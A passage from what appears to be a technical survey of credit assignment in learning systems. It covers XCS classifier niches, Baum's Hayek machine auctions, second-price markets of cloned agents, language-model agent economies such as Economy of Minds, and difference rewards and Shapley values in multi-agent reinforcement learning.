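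The average alone doesn't show whether a niche is safe, because a niche that usually has 16 rules might sometimes have none. According to the model, niche sizes follow a binomial distribution, the one that describes the number of heads in N coin tosses. The chance that a niche is empty at a given moment is (1 − p)^N. For one of the 32 niches, that is about one in 24 with 100 rules and one in eight million with 500. To keep a niche occupied with probability θ, the population has to satisfy

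N > −ln(1 − θ) ÷ p

With θ at 99 per cent and p at 1/32, the minimum is about 147 rules. The formula covers only one particular niche, although Butz and colleagues present it as a guarantee that no niche will be lost. A designer would need about 258 rules to be 99 per cent sure that all 32 niches are occupied at once.

Under the formula, keeping rules with many fixed digits requires a large population. If inputs are uniformly random, a niche defined by ten fixed digits occurs about once in 1,000 inputs and needs a population of about 4,700. Each additional fixed digit doubles the required population. Butz and colleagues say at one point that the population need only grow linearly with the number of digits, which contradicts their formula.

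XCS can also keep niche sizes steadier by letting the rules in an action set breed only when the average time since they last took part in breeding is long enough. This prevents a run of similar inputs from triggering a burst of births in one niche at the expense of the others. With 1,000 rules, and with crossover and mutation off at the end, a threshold of 200 steps cut the standard deviation of niche size from 5.2 to 2.9 without changing the average. But the system then breeds less often and learns more slowly.

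These figures apply to rules that XCS has already found. *Bounding the Population Size in XCS to Ensure Reproductive Opportunities* (Butz and Goldberg, 2003) derives a separate minimum population size for an earlier stage, when accurate rules first need a chance to reproduce.

### Rare and overlapping niches

In a population of 1,000 rules, a niche that reproduces once in 1,000 steps is empty 37 per cent of the time. If its input arrives while the niche is empty, XCS can create a matching rule but has to relearn that rule's value from the beginning.

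Even a niche that is common on average can lose all its rules during a long gap between its inputs. Suppose one of the 32 niches has 31 of 1,000 rules when its inputs stop arriving. With one random deletion per step, the expected number of rules left is about 11 after 1,000 steps and 0.2 after 5,000. Butz and colleagues therefore suggest basing the population size on the longest expected gap between a niche's occurrences.

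Tasks with several steps are expected to be harder, because the system visits some situations far more often than others. In Cliff and Ross's 14-cell corridor, the cell nearest the food has an 85 times larger payoff. XCS's breeding scheme would remove the advantage this gives, but under perfect play the creature would still visit that cell 14 times as often as the farthest one.

Sharing within a niche can help with rare cases. The original version of UCS, a relative of XCS, did not divide accuracy among the rules in a set. Bull reports that adding this sharing improved its results, particularly when some classes were much rarer than others.

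But the same division can put accurate rules at a disadvantage when they overlap. XCS splits a fixed amount of fitness among the members of an action set, so two perfectly accurate rules that always appear together get half each. Butz and colleagues tested XCS on predicting whether adding two three-digit binary numbers produces a carry, a task whose full solution has 36 overlapping rules. With 800 rules in the population, the smallest and most overlapping niches sometimes disappeared. One of them belongs to the condition ##1111, which matches four of the 64 possible inputs and shares three of those four with other rules in the solution.

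Ioannides, Barrett and Eder found greater losses in *XCS Cannot Learn All Boolean Functions* (2011). They wanted to predict which of 128 settings of a test program would exercise a particular signal in a digital signal processor. They used a conventional logic algorithm to find a minimal set of 60 accurate rules, and put all 60 into XCS at the start. With breeding turned off, the rules kept correct predictions and zero error, but many had reduced fitness because they overlapped. With breeding on, only 33 of the 60 were present after two million test trials, in a population of up to 3,000. XCS had lost and recently rediscovered 20 of those 33.

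Overlap between rules was a greater difficulty than the number of rules. In a second experiment, with a population of 300 rules, XCS kept all 16 rules for a smaller multiplexer but only about 60 per cent of the ten rules for a function whose rules overlapped.

Ioannides and colleagues conclude that XCS in its current form can't solve some problems, whatever resources it has. Two functions and a few settings are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and Butz and colleagues had found that larger populations help with overlap. Still, a population of 3,000 would have allowed 50 copies of each of the 60 rules, so a modest increase in size is unlikely to be enough.

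Such losses may not show up in performance. In the processor task, XCS still gave mostly correct answers because less general rules filled in for the missing ones. *An Approach to Analyze Niche Evolution in XCS Models* (Lanzi, 2025) describes a way to examine the population directly. Each rule records when it last belonged to an action set. Rules that were last active together have the same time stamp, so the number of different stamps estimates the number of active niches. The method works for any kind of condition, whereas researchers have usually tested models of niches only on rules written with 0, 1 and #.

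Overlapping rules can make the count of niches too low. If 11#:1 and #11:1 were both last active on input 111, they have the same stamp and are counted as one niche, even though each also matches an input that the other doesn't. An exact count would require comparing too many combinations of rules, so Lanzi keeps a list of each rule's earlier stamps and averages the counts over it. The average may still be too low, but it gave a reasonable estimate in his tests.

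Another approach avoids comparing rules from different niches. *Self Organizing Classifiers and Niched Fitness* (Vargas, Takano and Murata, 2013) divides the inputs among the cells of a grid that adjusts itself to the data. Each cell has its own small population and selects rules only within it. Fitness can then depend on payoff again, because a rule that earns 100 in one cell never competes with a rule that earns 300 in another. With 100 cells and at most 15 rules in each, the system learned to navigate two mazes with continuous positions and movements.

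Rare situations remained a weak point, however. When Vargas and colleagues reduced the number of rules per cell, the creature's movements became less consistent in some places. They explain that the creature then visited spots near a wall even less often, so the grid might have no cell for those spots, and therefore no protected population of rules.

### Idle rules inside a niche

Reward sharing controls how many rules a niche has, but not which ones. Suppose V's niche has 25 places and a reward of 100, and an idle rule like P matches the same inputs. If the program divides the reward equally among the active rules, every copy of V and P receives 4, whether there are 24 copies of V and one of P or one of V and 24 of P. V therefore has no advantage within the niche when it is rare.

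Which of them survives then depends on drift. If P and V start out equally common, each has an even chance of taking over all 25 places, which takes about 35 generations on average. If P takes over, the niche stops earning and P soon dies out as well, but the population has already lost V. With nine kinds of idle rule, all as common as V, the chance that V survives is one in ten. Ending the division of reward would not help, because U would start taking over again if every copy received the full reward.

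A designer could try to reward each rule only for what the population would lose without it. P would then get no reward, but neither would any of V's 25 copies, since the population can spare any one of them.

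## Agent markets with ownership and conserved money

Eric Baum, of the NEC Research Institute, kept Holland's chain of payments but changed the terms on which a rule may act, so that it would be hard for a useless rule to make money. He did not try to measure what each rule contributes. His Hayek machine is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people coordinate even though each of them knows only a little. It contains a population of small computer programs, which Baum calls agents. Each agent has its own money, called its wealth, and calculates a new bid for every situation, whereas a classifier rule bids a fixed fraction of its strength.

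### One owner at a time

Baum and Durdanovic attribute the problems of classifier systems to shared reward that no rule clearly owns. They add that these systems could rarely sustain a stable chain of more than a few rules.

Baum's remedy is to conserve money, so whatever one agent pays, another receives, and to let only one agent at a time own the right to act. The owner alone may change the world, collect reward from it and sell it to the next agent.

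These rules limit where profit can come from. Payments between agents leave their combined wealth unchanged, so the total can grow only through what the world pays. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if no agent accepts a losing deal, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing that payment. Baum had earlier stated the condition in terms of competition in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), where a new agent can enter the market only if its expected utility exceeds that of its direct competitors.

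The argument has two gaps. First, it holds only if bids are already close to what the state is worth. If an incumbent buys at 3 and sells at 8, an exact copy can bid 4 and make a profit of 4 while adding nothing. Second, agents that accept bad deals can keep useless agents solvent until their own money runs out.

Still, it would be harder for the idle rule P to profit in a Hayek machine. Under an equal split, it took half of A's income by being active at the same moment. Here it would have to buy the world from the previous owner and then sell it in the same state. Ownership also helps rule F, the camera-turning rule that earned nothing when payment depended on matched messages, because the next winner pays the previous owner regardless of what prompted the bid.

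### An auction step by step

The machine solves a problem through a series of auctions, each of which runs as follows:

1. Every agent simulates its own program on the current state and returns a number, which serves as its estimate of the value of the state it would produce.
2. Its bid is that number or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and carries out its actions.
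4. It keeps any reward from the world and receives the winning bid of the next auction.

Baum and Durdanovic list the bids from one solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to let a marked car out. The reward was 13. The last two columns are calculated from the bids and leave out taxes and the shares that agents pay to their creators.

| Auction | Winner | Pays | Receives | Profit |
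|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.741 | 13.853 | 0.112 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.853 | 13.000 | −0.853 |

The profits add up to 6.251, which is the reward of 13 minus the 6.749 that the first winner paid to the world. In the fifth auction, A1198 already owned the world and outbid everyone else, so it paid itself. This is how an owner refuses to sell at no cost. A1198 slightly overestimated the reward, so it paid 13.741 over its two turns and got back 13, but it made money on other puzzles.

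Wealth also determines which agents reproduce and which are deleted. An agent with more than ten times a fixed starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy the starting sum from its own money, so reproduction adds no money to the system. In return, the parent takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. Every agent pays a small tax on the instructions it executes, and the program deletes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting sum.

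### What the Hayek machine learned

The main test was Blocks World. Each problem has four stacks of coloured blocks. The machine must reproduce the first stack's sequence of colours on the second, moving one block at a time, and then declare that it has finished. It gets a reward equal to the height of the stack if the copy is right and nothing otherwise. Training began with single blocks and moved to taller stacks as the machine improved.

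In the best run, the machine solved almost 90 per cent of problems with three colours and goal stacks 200 blocks high. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence, and the only reward came at the end. The best rival method Baum and Durdanovic tested, a neural network trained by temporal-difference learning, solved stacks of up to eight blocks. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs, reliably solved stacks of no more than about four.

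The 200-block figure depends on NumCorrect, a function Baum and Durdanovic supplied that counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy are already right. Without it, the machine learned a rough substitute and solved stacks of about 50 blocks. With an extra instruction that made large mutations easier, it discovered the exact function, but this ran so slowly that after a week it had reached only 20 blocks. The neural network did worse than the machine in both cases, reaching eight blocks with NumCorrect and four without it, although its task was easier because the experimenters told it when the stack was complete. Planning programs, which search for a solution to one problem at a time and know the goal in advance, did better than the learning methods. One solved a 100-block problem in 11 minutes, though all its blocks started on the table with nothing on top of them.

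The trained population had 1,000 or more agents. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy, and hundreds of "stackers" each tried a different way of adding right ones. A stacker's bid rose with the number of correct blocks it would leave, so the one that would make the most progress won. When no stacker could improve the copy, a "closer" won and declared the problem finished.

This probably explains why credit did not reach the early agents in these chains as slowly as it reached early rules in the bucket brigade. A bid that rises with NumCorrect works for stacks of both ten and 100 blocks, so an agent that learns its price on short problems can use it on long ones without waiting for payments to pass back through a hundred successors.

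The machine did less well on Rubik's cube, where it learned to solve 80 per cent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those scrambled with 30. When rewarded for partial progress on fully scrambled cubes, it typically completed one layer and two more pieces, or about half the cube. Every version stopped improving after a few days, because the sequences of moves that would make further progress without undoing earlier work were too long for mutation to find. In Rush Hour, genetic programming solved none of the 40 puzzles. The machine solved 15 of them across different runs, but no single run solved more than nine at once.

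### What happens when the rules are broken

Baum and Durdanovic tested ownership by choosing each winner with probability proportional to its bid, as ZCS does. The machine then never solved more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube. Under this lottery, an owner can no longer refuse to sell, because a lower bidder may win anyway. But the lottery also picks worse actions. If the best of 1,000 agents bids 100 and the others bid 10 each, the best agent wins about one auction in 100. The experiment shows that the lottery ruins a large market, but not how much of the damage comes from lost property rights.

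The tests of conservation are cleaner. The economy failed when new agents or bugs introduced extra money. It also failed when money leaked away, and the highest safe tax was less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction.

Baum and Durdanovic also tried paying agents for creating other agents, hoping the machine would learn how to create good ones. The creators did learn something, since machines that used the creators' offspring performed 30 to 50 per cent better after a week than machines that replaced the offspring with random mutants. But matching patterns in other agents' code took so much time that the simpler scheme did just as well.

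Conserved payments also rule out some useful arrangements. An agent survives only if the agents that follow it bid more, on average, than it does. A programmer might give an emergency agent a high bid of 8 so that it acts first, then let routine agents that bid 5 take over. The emergency agent would lose 3 each time and eventually go broke. Baum and Durdanovic suspect that this is why the first Hayek machine needed extra reward for partial progress on large problems. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that with such rewards and some simple features, the machine learned to solve Blocks World problems of any size.

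Single ownership also means that only one agent can work at a time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose dividing the world into separately owned goods, so that agents can trade and transform them in parallel. Each agent would then have to value only its own inputs. The proposal leaves open how to find prices for many goods at once and how to define ownership of things that agents only partly observe. For markets with one owner, they suggest charging a small rent on the owner's wealth to stop an agent from keeping the world indefinitely.

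### Schmidhuber's systems and a difficult replication

Jürgen Schmidhuber had required conservation of credit before Baum did. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001), which reviews this history and tests a version of the Hayek machine, describes his 1987 designs, called PSALMs, as the first systems to conserve all credit apart from consumption and external reward. His 1989 "neural bucket brigade" applied the idea to a neural network, with connection strengths serving as money. But the 1987 designs did not strictly protect property. An agent could take another's money and use it for something that did not help the system, even though the total amount of money was conserved.

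Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of the Hayek machine. Baum and Durdanovic had reported five rules for this version that solve Blocks World at any height. When Kwee's group installed those rules by hand, the machine reached stacks of 20 within 800 problems, but it could not discover the rules on its own and usually got stuck at a height of about five. The group had simplified the agents, fixed the reward at 100 and added a different way of updating bids, which may partly explain the failure. They also report that many settings needed tuning, and that making the machine stable "still seems to remain an art".

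Progress slowed sharply when they let the five working agents produce exact copies of themselves as children, a result that matters for later markets. Each newborn agent bid slightly more than the current highest bidder, so it always won its first auction, and this probably kept interrupting a team that already worked.

Their memory experiment was more successful. They used a version of Cliff and Ross's maze with two identical-looking cells and gave the agents one bit of memory. The machine solved the maze after about 1,000 attempts. The population had grown to 1,000 or more agents and then shrunk to eight. An agent that set the bit early received the same payment of 100 as one that made a move, so the market paid for a contribution that mattered only several steps later.

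All eight agents bid 100, the full reward, but their wealth ranged from about 104 to 951. Since every agent was buying and selling for the same amount, these differences came from profits earlier in the run. A program that breeds its richest agents would have heavily favoured one of the eight, although nearly all of them were needed to solve the maze.

### Second-price auctions and cloned agents

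None of these experiments proves that agents pursuing their own profit will find the best overall behaviour. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for a different auction. The highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid:

profit = reward + γ × highest bid at the next step − second-highest bid now

As in ZCS, γ discounts later payments. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, which removes the reason to bid strategically. Suppose owning a state is worth 6 to an agent and its strongest rival bids 4. The agent pays 4 whether it bids 5 or 6, so bidding below 6 saves it nothing and could lose it a profitable purchase if the rival bid more. If it bids above 6, it risks paying more than the state is worth.

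Chang and colleagues show that the highest bidder is always the right agent to act if every agent bids the total reward expected when it acts now and the best agents act afterwards. They also show that these bids form a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs.

A second-price auction does not conserve money by itself. The seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, and no agent pays the difference. Chang and colleagues therefore give every agent at least one clone that performs the same action. At equilibrium the clones bid the same amount, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal and the seller receives what the buyer pays.

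There may be other equilibria, including bad ones. Suppose two agents value a state at 1 and 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change. Adding a clone of each agent does not rule this out in theory, because one agent could bid 100 while the other three bid 0. In the experiments, clones shared the same learned bidding policy, so the winner's clone would also bid about 100, and the winner would pay about 100 for something worth 1. Chang and colleagues prove that a single equilibrium remains, but their proof covers only tasks with a fixed number of steps and requires first removing every bid for which some other bid always does at least as well. The theorem does not guarantee that learning agents will reach that equilibrium.

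In one of their experiments, agents had to move right along a row of six states to earn 0.8, but could also move left. Markets without clones failed to learn the best route. When the seller received the same price the buyer paid, bids fell almost to zero, because an agent without a close rival does not have to pay much. When sellers received the highest bid and buyers paid the second-highest, bids were closer to the correct size, but the agent that moved left outbid the one that moved right. The best version used clones, and buyers paid and sellers received the second-highest bid, which conserves money even when two clones bid differently. In a larger test, agents rotated and shifted distorted images of digits until a fixed classifier could read them, and earned an average of 0.933 out of a possible 1.

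Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that perfect clones push every winner's profit to zero. In a market where different people own the agents, no owner would then have a reason to join or to copy a profitable agent.

They tested the opposite extreme in a small translation market. Translating French to English cost 50 cents directly and 2 cents through Spanish. With one agent for each pair of languages, many steps had only one serious buyer, which had no need to bid more than the minimum. The agents before it could not cover their costs and dropped out, which left earlier steps without competition too, until the market collapsed. A second-price auction prevented the collapse only because the operator paid the difference, which came to 88 cents on a task worth a dollar.

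When each step had several similar but unequal agents, the market worked under the old first-price rule, in which the winner pays its own bid to the previous winner. Agents learned to bid somewhat less than a state was worth to them, and competition kept them from bidding too low. Two agents per step were enough for some methods of learning to bid, and four were enough for all the methods.

Gemp and colleagues then built markets of language-model agents. In one, agents with access to different document collections gathered evidence, and another agent wrote the answer. This market succeeded on 73.4 per cent of tasks, against 48.4 per cent for a single agent using the same model. A single agent with a stronger model reached 78.8 per cent at about ten times the cost. On competition mathematics the market scored 74.8 per cent, about two points more than a prompted controller. On questions that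 required combining two paragraphs, the market and the single agent scored about the same, at 85.0 and 84.8 per cent.

The first of these gains depended on how the agents learned to bid. In the successful version, an agent bid a smaller share of its estimated value after a win and a larger share after a loss. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, success fell to 40.0 per cent, below the single agent's rate. As competition increased, an agent that raised its bid and still lost earned nothing. Because this was less than its past average, PPO lowered its next bid, although the agent needed to bid higher still. The markets were also less decentralised than the theory suggests, because a central language model scored each agent's relevance before the bidding.

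### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) presents a market that also breeds its agents, as a classifier system does. All the agents share one unchanging language model, and each has two prompts, a bid and some wealth. The model uses one prompt to decide whether the agent should wake up in the current situation, and follows the other if the agent's bid wins.

The awake agent with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the previous winner, or to the house if it is the first to act, and the last agent to act receives the reward for the outcome. This is the bucket brigade with a single active agent. All agents pay a periodic rent, and the program removes those that run out of money. It replaces them either by copying a rich agent's prompts with small changes (exploitation) or by rewriting a failed agent's prompts to correct what went wrong (exploration).

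No agent ever changes its bid. A newcomer bids slightly more than the highest competing bid in the first situation where it wakes up, so it wins at least one auction and gets a trial. If the incumbents bid 4 and the newcomer bids 4.1, it gains 1.9 whenever it can sell the result for 6, and later newcomers can outbid it. Bids rise until a newcomer enters at 6.1, loses 0.1 on each purchase and goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues also tried bids written by the language model, one constant bid for everyone, and Holland's bids in proportion to wealth, but outbidding the competition on entry and then keeping the bid fixed worked best.

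They prove that the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up close to the value of the best available agent. The proof assumes that each agent's average payoff stays the same over time and that good enough newcomers keep arriving. But an agent's payoff includes the next agent's bid, which changes as the population changes. "Value" here means what an agent can collect from the next buyer and the world, which may differ from what it contributes. Gemp and colleagues object that these agents are not really economic actors, because selection acts on their wealth but no agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more.

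Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. The headline figures often come from the best run, which can be much better than the average run.

| Task | Mean | Best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, one complete agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, one complete agent |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best, a rival self-improving system |
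| Cost of data transfer (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, a rival program-evolving system |

On the mathematics problems, the agents divided the work into planning, carrying out steps and checking them, and each could write only a short passage at a time. Before training, they solved 15.9 per cent of the problems. Training clearly taught them to work together, but on average they remained eight percentage points below a single agent that could write a full solution, and only their best run beat it. The single agent's score of 51.9 per cent was officially reported, not measured under the same conditions.

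On the finance task, the market beat a single agent by an average of 7.5 points, but the test had only 20 questions, so the lead amounts to one and a half questions. Each agent in the market had one of four research tools, while the single agent had all four. In the fifth task, laying out calculations efficiently on a computer chip, the market's average score was 39.3, against 43.1 for a single agent with the same model (lower is better).

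The finance task also shows which parts of the system matter most.

| Version | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by less than one question on average, while removing exploration halved it. The benefit seems to come mostly from rewriting the prompts of failed agents, and less from bidding for the right to act. Payments still matter indirectly because they determine which agents fail. On the mathematics problems, raising rent tenfold or changing the size of the reward lowered the mean by only two to five points.

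*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports the 57 per cent figure but not the mean. John notes that the populations had only 10 to 17 agents. The team still plans to compare the market, at equal cost, with a single stronger model and with a single model that uses more computation on each problem.

### Whether a generalist takes over

Qi and colleagues tested whether a market of specialists would collapse if one agent could do everything. They added a generalist with all four tools to the finance task. Its family grew briefly around the 11th and 12th training tasks, then shrank back to one agent. The families specializing in company filings and in web search kept growing, to roughly five to eight agents each.

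Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the prompts evolved. Corrections to the filings specialist's prompt addressed a few recurring errors, such as using the wrong fiscal year or confusing a total with the figure for one division. The generalist's prompt accumulated broad advice on breaking down questions, checking sources and keeping definitions consistent, which made the generalist more careful but not especially good at anything.

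Frozen bids may be part of the reason too. Suppose a generalist's work is worth 9 on filings and 1 on web searches, and the two are equally common. If it makes the same bid for both, it breaks even at 5. Until a good filings specialist arrives, the generalist can outbid a web specialist whose work is worth 3, just as an overgeneral rule outbids the correct one. Once a filings specialist bids more than 5, the generalist wins only the web searches, pays 5 for work worth 1, and soon goes bankrupt. A market can therefore remove an overgeneral agent, but only if a competitor wins the cases that subsidise it.

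One task with four tools is weak evidence that generalists can't dominate. All the agents used the same language model, so the test does not show what would happen if the generalist had a better one.

### An idle agent under the same payment rule

Qi and colleagues did not test whether an agent can still be paid for nothing, but the answer follows from their published payment rule. The calculations below are inferences from that rule.

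Suppose an agent bids 3, wins, and changes nothing. If it doesn't wake up again immediately, it has to sell to the next-highest bidder, which bids 2, so it loses 1. More generally, an idle agent wins only if no other awake agent bids more than it does, so as long as the same agents are awake on the next step, none of them will pay more than it paid. It can at best break even, and rent will eventually remove it. P, which prospered under an equal split, would fail here.

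If the idle agent wakes up again, it wins every auction and pays itself each time until the episode runs out of steps. It then loses the 3 it paid at the start. The population also loses the reward for that task, but the payment rule does not charge the idle agent for that loss.

The result changes if the idle agent's message wakes a different buyer. Suppose this buyer bids 5, so the idle agent gains 2. If the buyer then does work worth at least 5, the message was useful because it brought in the right agent. If the buyer can sell the result for only 1, it loses 4 each time, and the idle agent keeps gaining 2 without any progress on the task.

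Such a buyer is possible because bids are frozen. A newcomer that first competed against the agent bidding 2 would bid only slightly more than 2, and the idle agent would still lose money. The buyer must have set its bid of 5 in a better situation and then used it in a worse one. In the Hayek machine, an agent calculates its bid for each state, so it can bid less when it has less to gain.

The gains last until the buyer runs out of money. The buyer starts with 20 and loses 4 per task, so it reaches zero on the fifth task. The training program then removes the buyer, restores the other agents' wealth to what it was before that task, and tries the task again. The idle agent keeps the 8 it gained on the first four tasks.

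It may then find another buyer. The program can replace the bankrupt agent with a rewritten version that has new starting wealth, and the published training procedure shows no matching deduction from any other agent. If there is no deduction, each replacement adds new money, which is one of the breaches of conservation that ruined cooperation in the Hayek machine. However, the rewritten prompt may stop the replacement from activating on the same empty message.

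Something like this second outcome happened in the data-transfer task, where agents edited a program and an evaluator tested it. The first evaluator was prompted to wake up whenever there was new code, so an agent could have sold it changes that did not improve the program. Qi and colleagues do not report that any agent supported itself this way, but they found evaluators using up their limited tests on changes that did not affect the score. A later version of the prompt required lightweight checks before each test, which made the evaluator a more careful buyer.

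The final reward is another source of unearned income, because it goes to whichever agent acts last. If an episode continues after the real work is finished, an agent that acts only then could buy the result for 3 and collect a reward of 10. Newcomers would then bid the price up towards 10, and most of the money would reach the agent that did the work. But the useless last step could remain as long as the agent taking it made enough profit to cover the rent.

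Groups of agents are harder to deal with. Qi and colleagues show that payments within a group cancel out, so a colluding group goes bankrupt if it and every smaller group that might survive from it lose money to the rest of the market. In the example, the idle agent and its buyer together pay 3 and receive 1, so they lose 2 per task. But the idle agent alone makes a profit as long as new buyers keep arriving, so the proof doesn't guarantee its removal. Qi and colleagues accept that a group that breaks even or better may persist and could even form a monopoly. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion in their own markets to future work.

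## Dividing a team's reward among learned policies

Designers who train several AI agents together usually score the joint result and give every agent that score as its reward, instead of using a market. Each agent is a learned policy, usually a neural network in current systems, that maps what the agent observes to a probability for each possible action. After a trial, the training program makes the chosen action more likely if the reward was higher than usual and less likely if it was lower.

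A classifier rule always proposes the same action, so a program can only copy it, alter the copy or delete it. A policy can learn to act differently, which removes some of the credit assignment failures seen in classifier systems and changes the form of others.

### One score for every agent

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, ask which reward each agent should receive so that agents pursuing their own rewards also benefit the whole system. They found that giving every agent the team reward, the obvious choice, scales badly. Each agent has to detect its own effect on the total, and in a large team the other agents' effects obscure it.

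Suppose each agent starts by choosing at random between a good action, which adds 1 to the team's score, and a bad one, which adds nothing. The effect of an agent's choice is the same whatever the size of the team. But the other agents' choices also change the score, so an agent in a larger team needs more trials to measure its own effect. The last column gives the number of trials needed for a standard error of 0.25.

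| Agents in the team | Standard deviation of the others' total | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 144 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1,584 |

The team reward does push each policy in the right direction on average. If a policy works with probability p and idles otherwise, the average change in its preference for working is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (team reward when it works − team reward when it idles)

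The difference in brackets is 100 for the useful agent A, whose work earns the team 100, and zero for the idle agent P, whose actions make no difference. P still receives 100 on every successful trial, but it would receive the same for any other action, so the reward doesn't consistently favor any of them. P's presence also doesn't weaken A's learning signal, whereas under an equal split an idle rule halved A's strength.

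The harmful rule H, which lowered a reward from 100 to 80, could keep a strength of 400 in a classifier system. A policy in H's place would receive 80 for acting and 100 for holding back, so it would learn to hold back. This requires that the policy receive the team reward whether or not it acts. If the program rewarded only active agents, the policy would receive 80 for acting and nothing for holding back, so it would learn to act.

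A policy that could help but rarely tries is a harder case. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so a policy that works 1% of the time learns to work at about 1/25 the rate of one that works half the time. The nearly idle policy's reward also stays high if a teammate does the job.

Peter Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind described the lazy agent problem in a 2017 paper on value decomposition. After one agent learns something useful, a second agent's early attempts interfere with it and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do little. The same can happen without interference if the agents can replace each other. Suppose the team receives 100 when the task is completed and 0 when it isn't. If agent A completes the task on 90 per cent of trials, a second agent that could also complete it can raise the average reward only from 90 to 100. The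 second agent has to detect that gain of 10 in a reward that jumps between 0 and 100 with A's successes and failures.

### The difference reward and the Shapley value

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy was to pay each agent the difference it makes. If G is the team's score, the difference reward for agent i is

D = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

Agent i's actions cannot affect the second term, so any change in its behaviour that raises D raises the team's score by the same amount. In the example with good and bad actions, the subtraction removes the other agents' contributions exactly, so an agent in a team of 100 learns as easily as an agent on its own.

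The Shapley value, an alternative from game theory, is an agent's average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join the team. The table shows both measures for teams that score 100.

| Team | Agent | Team reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and idle P | A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A and idle P | P | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, a duplicate of A, and idle P | A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
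| A, a duplicate of A, and idle P | The duplicate | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| A, a duplicate of A, and idle P | P | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B, both needed | A | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| A and B, both needed | B | 100 | 100 | 50 |

As with duplicate rules, removing one copy of A doesn't lower the team's reward, so both copies have a difference reward of zero. The Shapley value gives each copy 50, because each adds 100 in the half of the orders where it joins before the other copy and nothing in the rest. P adds nothing in any order, so its Shapley value is zero.

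Shapley values always add up to the team's score. Difference rewards add up to zero for the two copies and to 200 for A and B, so a designer can't use them to divide a fixed sum. But difference rewards take much less computation. For ten agents, they need ten extra evaluations, one with each agent missing, while exact Shapley values need a score for each of the 1,024 possible subsets.

The difference reward also gives better incentives when agents incur a penalty for working. Suppose the penalty is 10. Under the difference reward, either copy of A would gain 10 by stopping. Once one stops, the other's difference reward rises from 0 to 100, so it keeps working and the team nets 90. Under the Shapley value, each copy nets 40 by working and nothing by idling, so both keep working and the team nets 80. If both copies stopped in the same update under the difference reward, each would then gain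 90 by starting again. A deleted rule can't restart, however, and a genetic algorithm that used difference rewards as fitness could delete both copies of a rule before either one's score reflected the loss.

### Counterfactual baselines and value decomposition

It isn't always clear what a team would do without one of its agents. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) builds on another of Wolpert and Tumer's measures, the aristocrat utility, which keeps the agent in the team. This measure subtracts, from the team's actual reward, the reward expected if the agent drew a new action at random from its own policy while the others' actions stayed the same. Researchers call the subtracted amount a counterfactual baseline.

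If A works on 80 per cent of trials and the team scores 100 only when it does, the baseline is 80. A gets 100 − 80 = 20 for working and 0 − 80 = −80 for idling, whereas the difference reward would give it 100 and 0. The gap between working and idling is 100 either way, so the average policy update is the same. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that subtracting any amount that does not depend on the agent's own actions leaves the average update unchanged, and that a well-chosen amount makes the updates less noisy.

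But A's average reward is now 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0, the same as P's. A counterfactual baseline is useful for comparing an agent's possible actions, but not for deciding which agents to keep, copy or reward. A classifier rule's strength had to serve both purposes.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA, which uses a critic to estimate a counterfactual baseline. The critic is a separate network that predicts the team's reward from all the agents' actions. Training it gets harder as teams grow, since ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions. Sunehag's value decomposition avoids this by learning a separate value for each agent and requiring the values to add up to the team's value. Each agent can then learn from its own value.

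When the worth of one agent's action depends on what another does, estimating individual credit with a sum of separate values can work worse than giving every agent the team reward. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with two agents that each chose one of four numbered actions. The team earned 1 if both numbers were even or both were odd, and lost 1 otherwise. Average regret over training, the shortfall from the best possible reward, was 0.144 with the sum and 0.104 when both agents received the team reward. Adding a term for each pair of actions to the sum reduced regret to 0.084.

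### Idle agents in a language-model team

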